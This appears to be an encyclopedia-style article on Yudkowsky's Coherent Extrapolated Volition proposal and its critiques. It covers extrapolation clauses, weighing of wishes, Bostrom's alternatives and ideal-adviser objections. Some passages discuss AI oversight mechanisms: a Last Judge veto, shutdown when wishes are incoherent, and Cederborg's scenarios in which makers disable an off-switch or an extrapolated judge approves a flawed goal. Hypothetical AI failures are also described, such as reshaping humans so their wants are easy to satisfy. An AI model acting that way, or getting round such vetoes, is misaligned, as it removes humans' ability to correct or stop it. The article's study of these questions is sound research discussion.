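# Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligence should do

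## What the 2004 essay proposed

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a superintelligent AI should aim at. In outline, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and were closer to the people they wish to be, then act on the wishes that these improved versions of humanity share. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed CEV in 2004, when he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). The proposal concerns which goal to give an AI, which is a separate problem from making a machine reliably pursue any goal at all.

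An AI that could redesign itself and outthink its makers would shape the future around whatever goal it had. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued that any list of good values programmers wrote for such an AI would go wrong, even if they installed it successfully. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, which can be written as a sum, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x), where x is a possible future and 245 stands for "a great many". Programmers who try to transfer the first ten will produce ten slightly inaccurate copies, V₁ to V₁₀, and leave out the other 235. The AI will then completely disregard whatever they left out. It might, for instance, sacrifice people's liberty to keep them from harm. Yudkowsky added that human minds do not really run on utility functions, so even this formalism introduces some error.

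Even a complete list would contain the moral mistakes of the people who wrote it. People alive in 2004 could remember segregated buses, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to think his own generation had finished learning. He complained that none of the other proposals for AI morality he had seen allowed for its authors being wrong.

CEV therefore has the AI work out what people would want, instead of giving it a list of values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010) similarly describes designers building a system to discover which goals people would want on reflection, without committing it to any one moral theory.

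Yudkowsky was clear that CEV addressed only one of the three problems he saw in building a safe superintelligence, which he ranked by theoretical difficulty. He thought the easiest, keeping a well-specified goal stable while the AI rewrites itself, was relatively straightforward. CEV addresses the second, choosing something nice for the AI to do. The hardest was finding a kind of goal that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity by accident. An AI trained to make humans smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He set that problem aside, warning that people drift towards arguing about goals because it is easy and fun.

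### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky used *volition* to mean what a person would want if their mistakes were corrected. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to take box B. A friend who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him get the diamond.

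In Yudkowsky's example, Fred chooses box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky described what has gone wrong in four ways: (1) Fred would have been happier with B; (2) he will predictably wish he had chosen B; (3) he wanted "the box containing the diamond", and A was only his guess at it; and (4) he would have chosen B had he known the facts. All four tests favor B here, which makes the example persuasive, but they could give different answers in other cases. A drug that left Fred delighted with an empty box would pass the first two tests and fail the third. CEV rests mostly on the fourth test, choice under better information, and uses predictable regret as a check on it.

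The box example needs only a very small correction. Yudkowsky then asked what Fred's volition would be on a harder matter, the code of a safe superintelligence, if Fred were a hunter-gatherer whose people had never heard of AI. Fred would need years of education, would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and might have to become cleverer. Today's Fred might not recognise the man he became. Yet today's Fred already has relevant wishes. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips.

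Some rule has to take a description of Fred's mind and return his volition. Yudkowsky called this rule the *dynamic* and described its workings in the essay as "something complicated". When asked how extrapolation would work, he answered that he had in mind a detailed model of each person, which the AI would use to estimate the result of an idealised experiment: put new knowledge into the person's mind, have them sit and think for a year, see what they believe after fifty years of growing up. This specifies what the AI should approximate but not how. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected to this gap in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), complaining that the theory was unclear about how a system would recognise human volition. The complaint is fair but limited, since Yudkowsky had said outright that he was describing what he wanted and not how to get it.

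A theory that lets one party overrule what another says he wants carries an obvious danger. Yudkowsky argued that in ordinary life, a person helping a friend, Fred, should not extrapolate Fred's wishes beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running others' lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over Fred's protests. Yudkowsky thought a wish-granting machine needed different precautions. In his view, a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous, then grants it anyway because Fred insists, has done something close to murder.

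### The definition, clause by clause

The essay defines CEV "in poetic terms" as what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It applies where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Both the extrapolation and the interpretation are to be done as people would wish.

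*Knew more* applies to the diamond case, where Fred would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was in it. Yudkowsky added a stubborn Fred, who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in B or discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find A empty. This Fred has no clean volition about the boxes. The clause doesn't specify how much knowledge to add or in what order, which could matter if the arguments a person hears first affect how they receive later ones. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a fuller statement Yudkowsky wrote years later, concedes that even a term like "know more" seems complicated and value-laden.

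*Thought faster* covers cases where a person has all the facts but reasons poorly. Someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would find and prefer a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extended the phrase to include thinking smarter, with more computing power or more neurons, but did not say how much smarter. The more a person's thinking is improved in this way, the less their present self may understand the result.

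Neither clause deals with Fred's wish to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts other people and must be stopped. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and that the rest is rationalisation. It would also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one. More knowledge would expose Fred's excuse, but he could know exactly why he wants Steve dead and still want it. The answer changes only when the AI extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, who would repudiate the killing and be horrified at his earlier self. The AI is justified in reducing the hatred because Fred already wishes to be rid of it, and that wish would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that celestial beings are a myth.

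Yudkowsky tied the clause *were more the people we wished we were* to a distinction between "human", what people are, and "humane", what they, being human, wish they were. The theory relies heavily on this clause, which is also where the extrapolation most needs a rule, and nobody has supplied one. People have several wishes about what to become, and these can conflict. Some people might wish they were less squeamish about violence. Arbital lists three directions in which to extrapolate an individual (more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control) and notes that the third raises the question of which parts of the self ought to control which others.

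Yudkowsky included the clause *had grown up farther together* because the first three clauses, applied to one person at a time, would yield what each would become after deciding everything "alone in a padded cell". He wanted the extrapolation to include the ways people change one another's minds, partly for realism and partly to capture the social forces that make people nicer. The second reason fits a little awkwardly with a procedure that is supposed not to presume its answer. Including social influence also raises the question of which conversations the AI would imagine, and among whom. Yudkowsky suggested that people's extrapolated volition might be to leave out some social influences. He granted that social interaction was probably intractable to predict, though no more so than a single person's volition.

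The clauses about convergence and coherence concern two kinds of disagreement. *Converges* refers to disagreement between the different ways the same people might develop. If humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI should keep the options open and wait. *Coheres* refers to disagreement between different people, and it requires a method of weighing their wishes, which may add up or cancel out.

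The clause *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* gives people a say over which of their desires count. Before the procedure works out what Fred wants, it checks whether Fred would want a given desire included. Yudkowsky tried to show that this need not be circular, though it looks so. It is useless to ask what definition of "flongy" a person would choose if they were flongier, but one can ask what definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more and thought faster. One can then ask that wiser person the same question, and so on, tracking how far the answer has moved from the original person. The answers may converge, but Yudkowsky gave no proof that they do, or that they always converge on the same result. The last clause, *interpreted as we wish that interpreted*, lets the whole procedure rewrite or replace itself.

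### Spread, muddle and distance

To say how far an extrapolated wish deserves trust, Yudkowsky introduced three measures, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace.

*Spread* is unpredictability. A person might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a 30% chance of wanting one that depends on quantum randomness, unknown facts or a calculation too large to carry out. The third case has spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want a banana if they got one tomorrow but would complain indignantly if they didn't. Learning more about bananas would not obviously resolve the contradiction.

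*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person and how firm the steps leading to it were. Fred's actual decision is at distance zero. At short distance, he would readily agree once someone explained, as with the boxes. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion became obvious in retrospect. Yudkowsky put Fred's renunciation of the murder here. A long-distance volition is completely incomprehensible to the person it was extrapolated from.

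Reducing one measure can increase another. Extrapolating Fred's wish to be a better person adds distance but can reduce spread. For example, someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. The same extrapolation can also increase spread, because doubt about what kind of person to become affects every later choice.

Spread in individuals need not prevent an AI from predicting the views of the population as a whole. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could not predict what any one person would think, but was 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of the population agreeing on some proposition. He thought this might be enough for what he called emergency first aid to civilisation, and he guessed that people would want about that much from the AI.

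### How wishes are weighed

Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, where those volitions have little muddle or spread and no strong disagreement counters them. Coherence increases as more people agree and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or "more settled philosophy". It decreases as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. This differs from a majority vote because a minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10%.

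Yudkowsky gave no formula for weighing these wishes. In a toy calculation that is not from the essay, each side's score is its share of the population multiplied by the strength and clarity of its wish, both rated from 0 to 1. If the 60% have strength 0.2 and clarity 0.5, they score 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06. If the 10% have strength 0.9 and clarity 0.9, they score 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 and prevail. If the majority's strength were 0.3 instead, it would score 0.09 and win. Because the result depends on such small differences, a formula would need a scale for comparing how strongly different people want things, and nobody has built one. The essay's definition of strength also includes both emotion and settled philosophy without ranking them, so it doesn't settle whether a fanatic's wish is stronger than a calm philosopher's.

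Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it. The more of the future an act would close off, the more agreement the AI would need before taking it. The AI could rule out a narrow slice of possible futures with relatively little consensus, because nearly everything else would stay open, but it would need a lot of consensus to steer humanity into a narrow slice.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that extrapolates so far that our future selves are beyond our comprehension, and finds an 80% probability that they attach huge value to cheesecake for no reason we could grasp. This would be a poor reason to encourage people now to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation is mistaken, the ban does little harm, whereas a civilisation devoted to cheesecake would have given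 up nearly everything else. Distance and spread should therefore weaken the case for encouraging an action much faster than the case for forbidding one.

This is a sensible rule of caution, but it depends on measuring how wide a slice of the future is, and Yudkowsky did not provide a way to do that. Without one, the same decision can count as a "yes" or a "no" depending on how it is worded. For example, forbidding the destruction of cheesecake is also a positive act against anyone who wanted to destroy it. A few pages later, Yudkowsky treated these rules of weighing as provisional.

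When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI must leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown instead of guessing. Yudkowsky insisted on this because a designer could always get an answer by quietly changing the question. If the AI finds nothing coherent in what humanity wants, that is the result, and a procedure that forces agreement no longer measures what humanity wants. Hibbard pointed out that an AI that shuts itself down does nothing to prevent another group from building a superintelligence by other means. This bears on whether the plan would protect anyone, but it isn't a reason to prefer an AI that guesses.

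### "Collective volition"

The idea is older than its current name. Members of the SL4 mailing list, where Yudkowsky and others discussed superintelligence, were debating "volition-based Friendliness" by June 2002. One post, *Re: QUES: CFAI*, described it as the best model of morality that Yudkowsky could come up with in 2001. In June 2004, Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* carried his announcement of the new essay under the title "Collective Volition". The older wording persisted in an August 2005 list post, *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, which discussed "extrapolated collective volition", and in Hibbard's use of "collective volition" that December. It also survives in places in the essay itself.

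Within days of the announcement, readers were asking what kind of thing a collective volition was. Michael Roy Ames suggested on the list that it was data the AI would consult to learn what humans want before working out how to bring that about. Yudkowsky (2004) rejected this on 12 June in *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*. He answered that the AI "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition", so there is no separate agent that looks up what humans want and tries to satisfy it.

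One reason is that an AI with the fixed goal of satisfying human wants as far as possible could succeed by altering humans until their wants are easy to satisfy. If the AI instead acted on its best estimate of what extrapolated humanity would choose, it would alter people in this way only if it expected extrapolated humanity to choose that.

The other reason concerns how to describe a human mind. Economists and decision theorists often model an agent as maximising expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. Yudkowsky noted that people do not behave this way, and that in the original mathematics the utility function is deduced from choices that obey certain consistency axioms, so an agent's wants are a summary of its decisions. He therefore replaced the question "What would extrapolated humankind want?" with "What would extrapolated humankind decide?", which he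 considered more general. The new question covers matters that a utility function cannot settle by itself, such as whether to maximise at all or to stop at an outcome that is good enough.

This is consistent with the example of the boxes, even though the lesson there was to set Fred's decision aside. Fred chooses box A as he is, with his false belief, whereas the decision that matters in the mailing list discussion is the one humanity would make after the extrapolation.

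In the earlier title, "collective" identifies whose volition is meant. In the later one, "extrapolated" indicates that this volition can differ from anyone's present decisions, and "coherent" limits what the AI may act on. Readers often mistake "coherent" for a prediction that humanity's idealised wishes will agree. In a remark quoted on LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explained that an extrapolated volition need not be coherent, and that the AI "should only act on the coherent parts". Where a person or a species might develop in several directions, the AI should keep acceptable paths open and not choose between them. Arbital gives the example that if nearly everyone, extrapolated, would want not to be turned into paperclips but would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice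 of toppings.

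## Why the procedure can replace itself, and the Last Judge's veto

Yudkowsky left much of CEV unsettled, including how to compare the strength of two people's wishes. He thought these gaps were acceptable because the programmers' version, which he called the *initial dynamic*, only has to start the process. It is meant to find out what procedure humanity would prefer instead. He put the question in three increasingly general forms: what method of extrapolation would people want, what should the code of a safe superintelligence look like, and what piece of code does humanity want to run? The AI then replaces the initial dynamic with the procedure it finds.

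The replacement might be a better method of extrapolation, a legislature, a constitution or even a god. If people's extrapolated wish is that nobody act on their extrapolated wishes, the AI shuts down. Yudkowsky saw this as an escape hatch. The AI would change the rules when people objected, or in advance when it could predict an objection.

The programmers still have to write an initial dynamic that extrapolates people well enough to answer a very hard question, which is what they would want to replace it with. If it misreads people badly, it will also misread which replacement they want. Yudkowsky thought programmers could spend years adjusting it before it rewrote itself. He also accepted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard. That didn't trouble him as long as people would be happy living under any of them.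 But as he wrote, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and the makers keep some influence through their choice of starting point.

### CEV as a "Nice Place to Live"

Yudkowsky distinguished the initial dynamic from CEV as a "Nice Place to Live", a longer-term arrangement in which the AI keeps acting on humanity's shared wishes. He suggested that the AI set a few background rules that work like laws of nature and leave the details of individual lives alone. People should be able to understand these rules and learn all of them in a reasonable time. He hoped the arrangement would give humanity time to grow up. People would then move gradually to direct voting as they became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

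Yudkowsky liked these rules but kept them out of the initial dynamic. They are guesses, they add code that could go wrong, and they matter only if people choose to live under CEV. An initial dynamic fit to launch should be able to work them out itself. Some rules are also hard to remove once in place. For example, if every change requires a compromise, anyone who wants to abolish that requirement has to compromise on how to abolish it.

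Yudkowsky had made this mistake himself. His rules for weighing wishes favoured blocking an action over taking one, so any large improvement might need almost unanimous support. Within two days of writing the essay, he realised that this could trap humanity in the programmers' first attempt. He decided that the weighing rules belonged mainly to the Nice Place to Live, and that a sufficiently strong win might need to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. This makes the programmers' errors easier to correct, but it also weakens the protection of minorities, since the strong win might be for something that a minority dreads.

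### Advice for al-Qaeda programmers

Because the starting procedure affects the result, it matters whose wishes go into it. Yudkowsky wanted to include everyone, and he argued for this by imagining that al-Qaeda programmers were about to build the first superintelligence. They are brilliant enough to have solved the technical problems. They still want to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women to men, but they honestly fear that they have misunderstood something and will ruin the future of Islam. The argument has six steps:

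1. The programmers may be deeply wrong about morality in ways they cannot see, so they need advice that would rescue even someone in that position.
2. To find it, they ask what they would tell an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence and was equally afraid of getting it wrong.
3. He would ignore an instruction to study the Qur'an and carry it out. He would listen only to advice that he would also want them to follow.
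4. Neither side can therefore recommend a rule that puts its own people first. The programmers cannot tell him to extrapolate only Muslims.
5. They can tell him not to trust his present self, to work out what he would think if he knew more and had grown up farther with other people, and to include the whole world in the extrapolation.
6. They too may be wrong, so they should take the same advice.

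Yudkowsky put himself in the American's place and said that he followed the advice he would give the terrorists.

The argument works only on people who doubt themselves. Yudkowsky gives the example of Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world. If people advising a programmer couldn't name themselves as the beneficiary, nobody else would say to listen to Dennis. That is a good reason for other people to ignore Dennis, but it doesn't give him any reason to change his mind.

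Step 4 rules out selfish advice but leaves more than one alternative. A commenter on Arbital listed other rules that people might defend, such as counting everyone who has ever lived or weighting people by their current influence. The commenter also objected that equal weights seem poorly suited to stopping researchers, investors and regulators from fighting over AI, since almost all of them would lose most of their influence. The al-Qaeda argument therefore supports including people who disagree with the makers, but it doesn't establish that each living person should count equally. Yudkowsky did argue against giving wiser people more weight. The programmers would have to define wisdom, which he called taking over the world by proxy, and al-Qaeda's programmers would pick their own wise men.

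The two sides also accept the procedure partly because they expect different results from it. The terrorists think that people who reflected for long enough would see the truth of Islam. They know that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they want the AI to extrapolate far enough to get past today's opposition. On Arbital, Yudkowsky compared such opponents to two scientists who disagree about an electron's mass. One thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI or accept 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ as a compromise, but both could agree to let the AI work out the mass from the evidence. He noted that this is easier to agree on before the AI has produced an answer. The comparison overstates the case for CEV, because an electron has one mass whoever measures it, whereas Yudkowsky himself thought it unlikely that everyone has the same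 moral question in their head.

He also applied the argument to the past. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence, they might have told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Letting the AI's values drift wouldn't have helped, since most change isn't improvement. Asking it to predict what people would believe a thousand years later wouldn't have worked either, because the AI's own actions would affect the answer, and people left to themselves might by then have wrecked their brains in pursuit of bliss. The Greeks needed a test for moral progress that didn't require them to know where it led. Yudkowsky's test counts a change of mind as progress if it comes from the improvements that CEV extrapolates, such as knowing more.

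The Greek case is easier to accept than the al-Qaeda one because modern readers already think the Greeks were wrong about battle. We may be wrong about something just as important. But the argument appeals partly because readers assume the Greeks, after enough reflection, would have ended up with values like ours, and the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

### Collective first, individual later

Some readers asked why the AI should combine people's wishes when it could extrapolate each person separately and give each what they want. Yudkowsky thought this might be a good eventual outcome but was a bad way to start, because the programmers would have to decide permanently who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. A baby's mind contains no plan to become an ordinary adult, so an AI that extrapolated the baby alone might turn it into some kind of super-infant. A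 collective procedure could later switch to an individual one, but Yudkowsky thought an individual procedure could never become collective.

In the essay's fourth question, Christian Rovner objected that a majority might override people's inalienable rights. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about such rights only from the people who believe in them, and that if most of extrapolated humanity doesn't share the belief, the majority might win. He asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of rights to have power over him. Rovner answered that he wanted them to have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky said that building this into the AI would impose libertarianism on humanity, which a libertarian who refuses to impose his will on others should also refuse to do.

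This reply is weaker than it looks, because people under an individual procedure could still agree to make decisions together. They couldn't bind those who refused, and libertarians regard that limit as the whole point. The collective procedure can also be irreversible for a minority, who can leave only if the majority's extrapolated wishes allow it. Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism is correct, his design is wrong even given the one-way argument. He defended the design on the grounds that he didn't know whether libertarianism was correct, and he preferred a mistake that humanity might be able to undo.

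He applied the same reasoning to a Bill of Rights. He guessed that the AI's second procedure would include one, but said that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

### One person, one bit

The programmers might want to see what the AI is going to do before they let it run permanently. Yudkowsky considered having them appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it with a single bit. The judge could stop the AI but couldn't ask for changes.

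Yudkowsky wasn't sure that anyone should look at the outcome. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800, many of whom would be horrified that the federal government forced every state to treat black people as people. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake. Yudkowsky thought a good future was certain to contain something that would horrify people today, so the judge's horror wouldn't show that the AI had failed. He pictured a judge seeing parents weep because the AI had diverted their babies from growing into humans, then reading wise philosophical arguments for why this was right. It is hard to see how the judge could tell whether this was moral progress or a disaster.

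Yudkowsky's general safety rule was to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do. By this rule, the programmers shouldn't launch the AI irrevocably until it is significantly better than they are at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. He thought a finished theory of AI safety would settle whether they also needed a Last Judge, and warned that a judge would be hard to set up safely. Yet when Rovner pressed him about coercion, he relied on the judge, or whatever check the theory required, to keep CEV from doing "arbitrarily awful things", though he hadn't yet designed that safeguard.

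Yudkowsky stated the dilemma more sharply on Arbital. Greeks who looked at the result of their own CEV would notice the lack of glorious deaths and might throw away a good future. Greeks who refused on principle to look might miss a fault in the program, and the AI would turn their world into paperclips. He suggested that one volunteer might look from inside a room rigged with explosives that go off if the volunteer rejects the outcome. The programmers would then learn only that the volunteer had rejected it, which would make it harder for them to adjust the AI to their own taste. But the explosives don't make the volunteer any wiser, and they give the volunteer a strong personal reason to approve. Yudkowsky also warned that a detailed prediction might contain material that could manipulate anyone who saw it.

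If the Last Judge vetoed the outcome, the programmers would go back and try another definition, and with enough retries they could steer the result. Yudkowsky therefore set the limit at three attempts. Choosing one of *n* options conveys log₂ *n* bits, so three attempts give the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. Sixteen attempts would give them 4 bits, and he thought they should be extremely reluctant to go that far.

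Counting bits of influence is a useful discipline, but it doesn't measure how much the options differ. One bit is enough to choose between a flourishing civilisation and an empty planet. The makers also choose which definitions to try. For later attempts, Yudkowsky suggested, among other things, extrapolating a generic human with "an initial push toward altruism", and a maker who decides what counts as altruism has far more than 1.6 bits of influence.

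### A selfish majority

The veto matters most if the AI works as its makers intended and most people turn out to be selfish. Yudkowsky supposed that 80% of humanity remained selfish after extrapolation. This majority wouldn't vote to make themselves suffer, but they might let everyone do anything with their own computers, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The majority would lose nothing under this rule, and it would distress only the other 20%. The majority might also vote to disenfranchise the 20%, or to ensure that they grew up selfish too.

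Yudkowsky doubted that most people were like this, but called it "a real possibility" under CEV. He still refused to let programmers tamper with the initial dynamic to rule it out. Tampering, like forcing agreement, would mean they were no longer asking what humanity wants, and it might exclude something better than they had understood. The programmers could instead decline to launch the AI, or leave that decision to a Last Judge. Yudkowsky said this would leave humanity no worse off than before, though Hibbard's point about rival groups applies here too.

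In a comment in December 2010, Yudkowsky described another possible veto. The extrapolated volition of the Singularity Institute's donors would get one chance to reject the whole process, with no control over its details. He proposed weighting donors by the share of their income they gave, or by some other measure of effort. Someone who gave $5,000 out of $50,000 would count for ten times as much as someone who gave $50,000 out of $5 million. After extrapolation, the donors should be better than a shocked contemporary at recognising moral progress, but the veto would give them a power that nobody else had. Yudkowsky also saw that he would have to stop the main procedure from designing a plan that only just got past the veto.

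Arbital contains a fuller version. Yudkowsky there supposes that 90% of extrapolated humanity would allow people to own and hurt artificial people, and would want this strongly enough to outweigh the minority's objections. Fairness to the majority is then a poor reason for the makers to give up control, since the majority's victims also deserve fairness. He proposed a check in three stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth. It removes any worry they have about the coming check, so that the check can't influence the result.
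2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and they vote yes or no on everyone's CEV. They have to judge whether the result is too horrible to allow, without considering whether they would do better by rejecting it. If they vote yes, the AI goes ahead.
3. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out those parts of people's decision-making that would disregard others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this fallback too. If they reject it, the AI shuts down and the makers think again.

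Yudkowsky saw "poetic justice" in the filter, since someone who thinks it acceptable to override others can hardly complain when others override him. This answers the would-be slave owner well, but not a considerate person who contributed nothing to the project and asks why contributors get a special vote. The check spares any living person from judging the future, and it offers a middle option between allowing a cruel outcome and shutting the system down. It also lets the makers decide who counts as a contributor, how much each contribution is worth and what the filter removes. Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of tampering in 2004, though the filter does it on a smaller scale.

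Thomas Cederborg, who writes about the choice of goals for AI, raised a different problem in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*. He considered an off switch held by an extrapolated version of a man named Steve. If the programmers have misunderstood what a human mind is, the extrapolation might produce a mind that knows it isn't really human and feels it has no right to veto a human project. Steve can't see what is wrong with the AI's goal, so he doesn't stop the launch, and the extrapolated mind sees the fault but approves anyway. The same misunderstanding could affect both the AI's goal and the veto, since both rely on extrapolation. This is a serious worry for the three-stage check, because the contributors' vote could contain the error it is supposed to catch.

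Cederborg also thought that reckless makers who were sure of their goal could remove the switch. More careful makers, racing a rival whose AI they had good reason to fear, might mistake the switch's repeated vetoes for a malfunction and disable it. He didn't oppose such switches, but compared them to a seatbelt, which becomes dangerous if the driver believes it protects against every effect of a crash.

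## Would idealised wishes agree, and on anything good?

Nick Bostrom brought CEV to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014), which devotes much of chapter 13 to it. He explains the proposal sympathetically more than he opposes it. He counted seven arguments for it in Yudkowsky's essay and read three of them as versions of one point, that nobody can write explicit rules for a helpful AI without unintended consequences. The other four were that CEV allows for moral growth, keeps programmers from hijacking humanity's future, gives people less reason to fight over the AI's goal, and leaves humanity in charge of its own destiny.

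Bostrom also called the proposal schematic, because its designers would still have to set several parameters, such as how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. Another parameter is the extrapolation base, the set of beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates. "Everyone" might or might not include embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, animals and digital minds. Arbital defends starting with living humans because they can choose to include others. If people would want animals protected after enough thought, the AI will protect them, whereas including animals from the start would lock in a choice that people might regret. For example, an extrapolated animal might want to rule over other suffering animals.

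### Bostrom's two alternatives

Bostrom set out two other possible goals for designers to choose. Under the first, moral rightness, the AI would do whatever is morally right, relying on its superior intelligence to work out what that is. Designers would no longer need to decide whose wishes count or how to combine them, and the AI would do the right thing even if humanity's idealised wishes were vile. But this works only if there are moral facts to find and the designers can convey what they mean by "right". Bostrom suggested that the AI could fall back on CEV, or shut down, if it found no such facts.

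Success might also be bad for us. If the right act is to create as much pleasure as possible, the AI might convert everything, including human beings, into whatever material produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom's second alternative, moral permissibility, is meant to avoid this. The AI considers only morally permissible acts, which rules out atrocities, and picks one that humanity's CEV would prefer. Because it doesn't have to do the morally best thing, it could leave humanity a home even if using the space for something else would be morally better.

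This combination is attractive, but it needs both a working CEV and a working account of morality, so it has the difficulties of both. It also protects humanity only if morality permits actions that are less than the best. Strict utilitarians think it doesn't, and if they are right, the second goal becomes the same as the first.

Rightness and CEV may be closer than Bostrom's scheme suggests. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* proposes that when a person asks what is right, they are asking what they would conclude if they knew more, considered more arguments and understood themselves better. A pill that made someone want to murder children wouldn't make murder right, because "right" refers to the extrapolation of the mind they have now, before taking it. On this theory, an AI that did what one person means by "right" would be following that person's extrapolated volition.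 Two people might still mean different things by the word, and even one person's extrapolation might have more than one result.

### One person, many ideal selves

Philosophers were arguing about the idealised wishes of a single person before CEV existed. Peter Railton held that a person's good is what they would want for their actual self if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. Connie Rosati called such accounts ideal-adviser theories, and David Sobel attacked them in 1994. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson asked whether Sobel's objections also apply to CEV. Ideal-adviser theories are attempts to define a person's good, whereas CEV needs only a usable approximation to it, though there must still be something to approximate.

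Sobel argued that some lives can be judged properly only by someone who has lived them. Suppose an adviser has to compare life as a monk with life as a parent. Living as a monk first may change how the adviser experiences parenthood, and the reverse order may produce a different verdict. The adviser could instead live each life without remembering the others and recover all the memories at the end, but nobody knows whether a mind could sensibly compare so many incompatible memories at once. Sobel added that a perfected adviser might see the ordinary person as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

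Muehlhauser and Williamson replied by proposing a parliament of selves, in which the AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in their life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions vote and trade with one another, so no single sequence of experiences decides the result. Someone still has to choose which versions take part, though, and choosing mainly those who became monks would favour monastic life.

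The worry about being better off dead is easier to answer. A commenter on Arbital suggested giving the improved self only knowledge and skills that the actual person could acquire with enough time, so that it would see them as misinformed rather than hopeless. Another reply, in the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, draws on the finding in behavioural economics that people typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. An adviser imagining a return to ordinary life would feel an enormous loss that the ordinary person, who never had the adviser's powers, doesn't feel. The AI should therefore correct for the adviser's perspective before taking the advice.

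A different approach is to study why people's desires change as they learn more, as proposed in a comment on *Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about Sobel's argument. If the causes are familiar ones, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy, the AI could use those directly instead of the imaginary advisers. That would be simpler, but it would bring back the list of values that CEV was supposed to replace.

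Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) explains why it matters when a person's ideal selves disagree. People often ask what they would think if they understood a situation better or weren't blinded by an emotion. The answer can be treated as evidence about what is valuable, or as what determines it. If it is only evidence, then when two ideal selves disagree, at least one of them is mistaken. If it determines what is valuable, no further fact settles which of them is correct. Carlsmith concluded that a person can't leave every such choice to an idealised self, because they first have to choose which idealised self to listen to.

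Knowing more may not settle what a person would want, as an example from the comments on a 2026 LessWrong post shows. Someone enjoys "heat" in their mouth but doesn't know that chilli and hot soup produce it in different ways. Once they learn this, they might value temperature, spiciness, both or neither. All of these responses are reasonable, and none follows from what they wanted before.

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, gives the example of Hitler gaining perfect knowledge and perfect control over his own mind. If the knowledge comes first, he learns that the problems he blamed on Jews have other causes, and drops his antisemitism in embarrassment. If the control comes first, he worries that his values might drift, and fixes his Nazi ideals in place so that no later discovery can change them.

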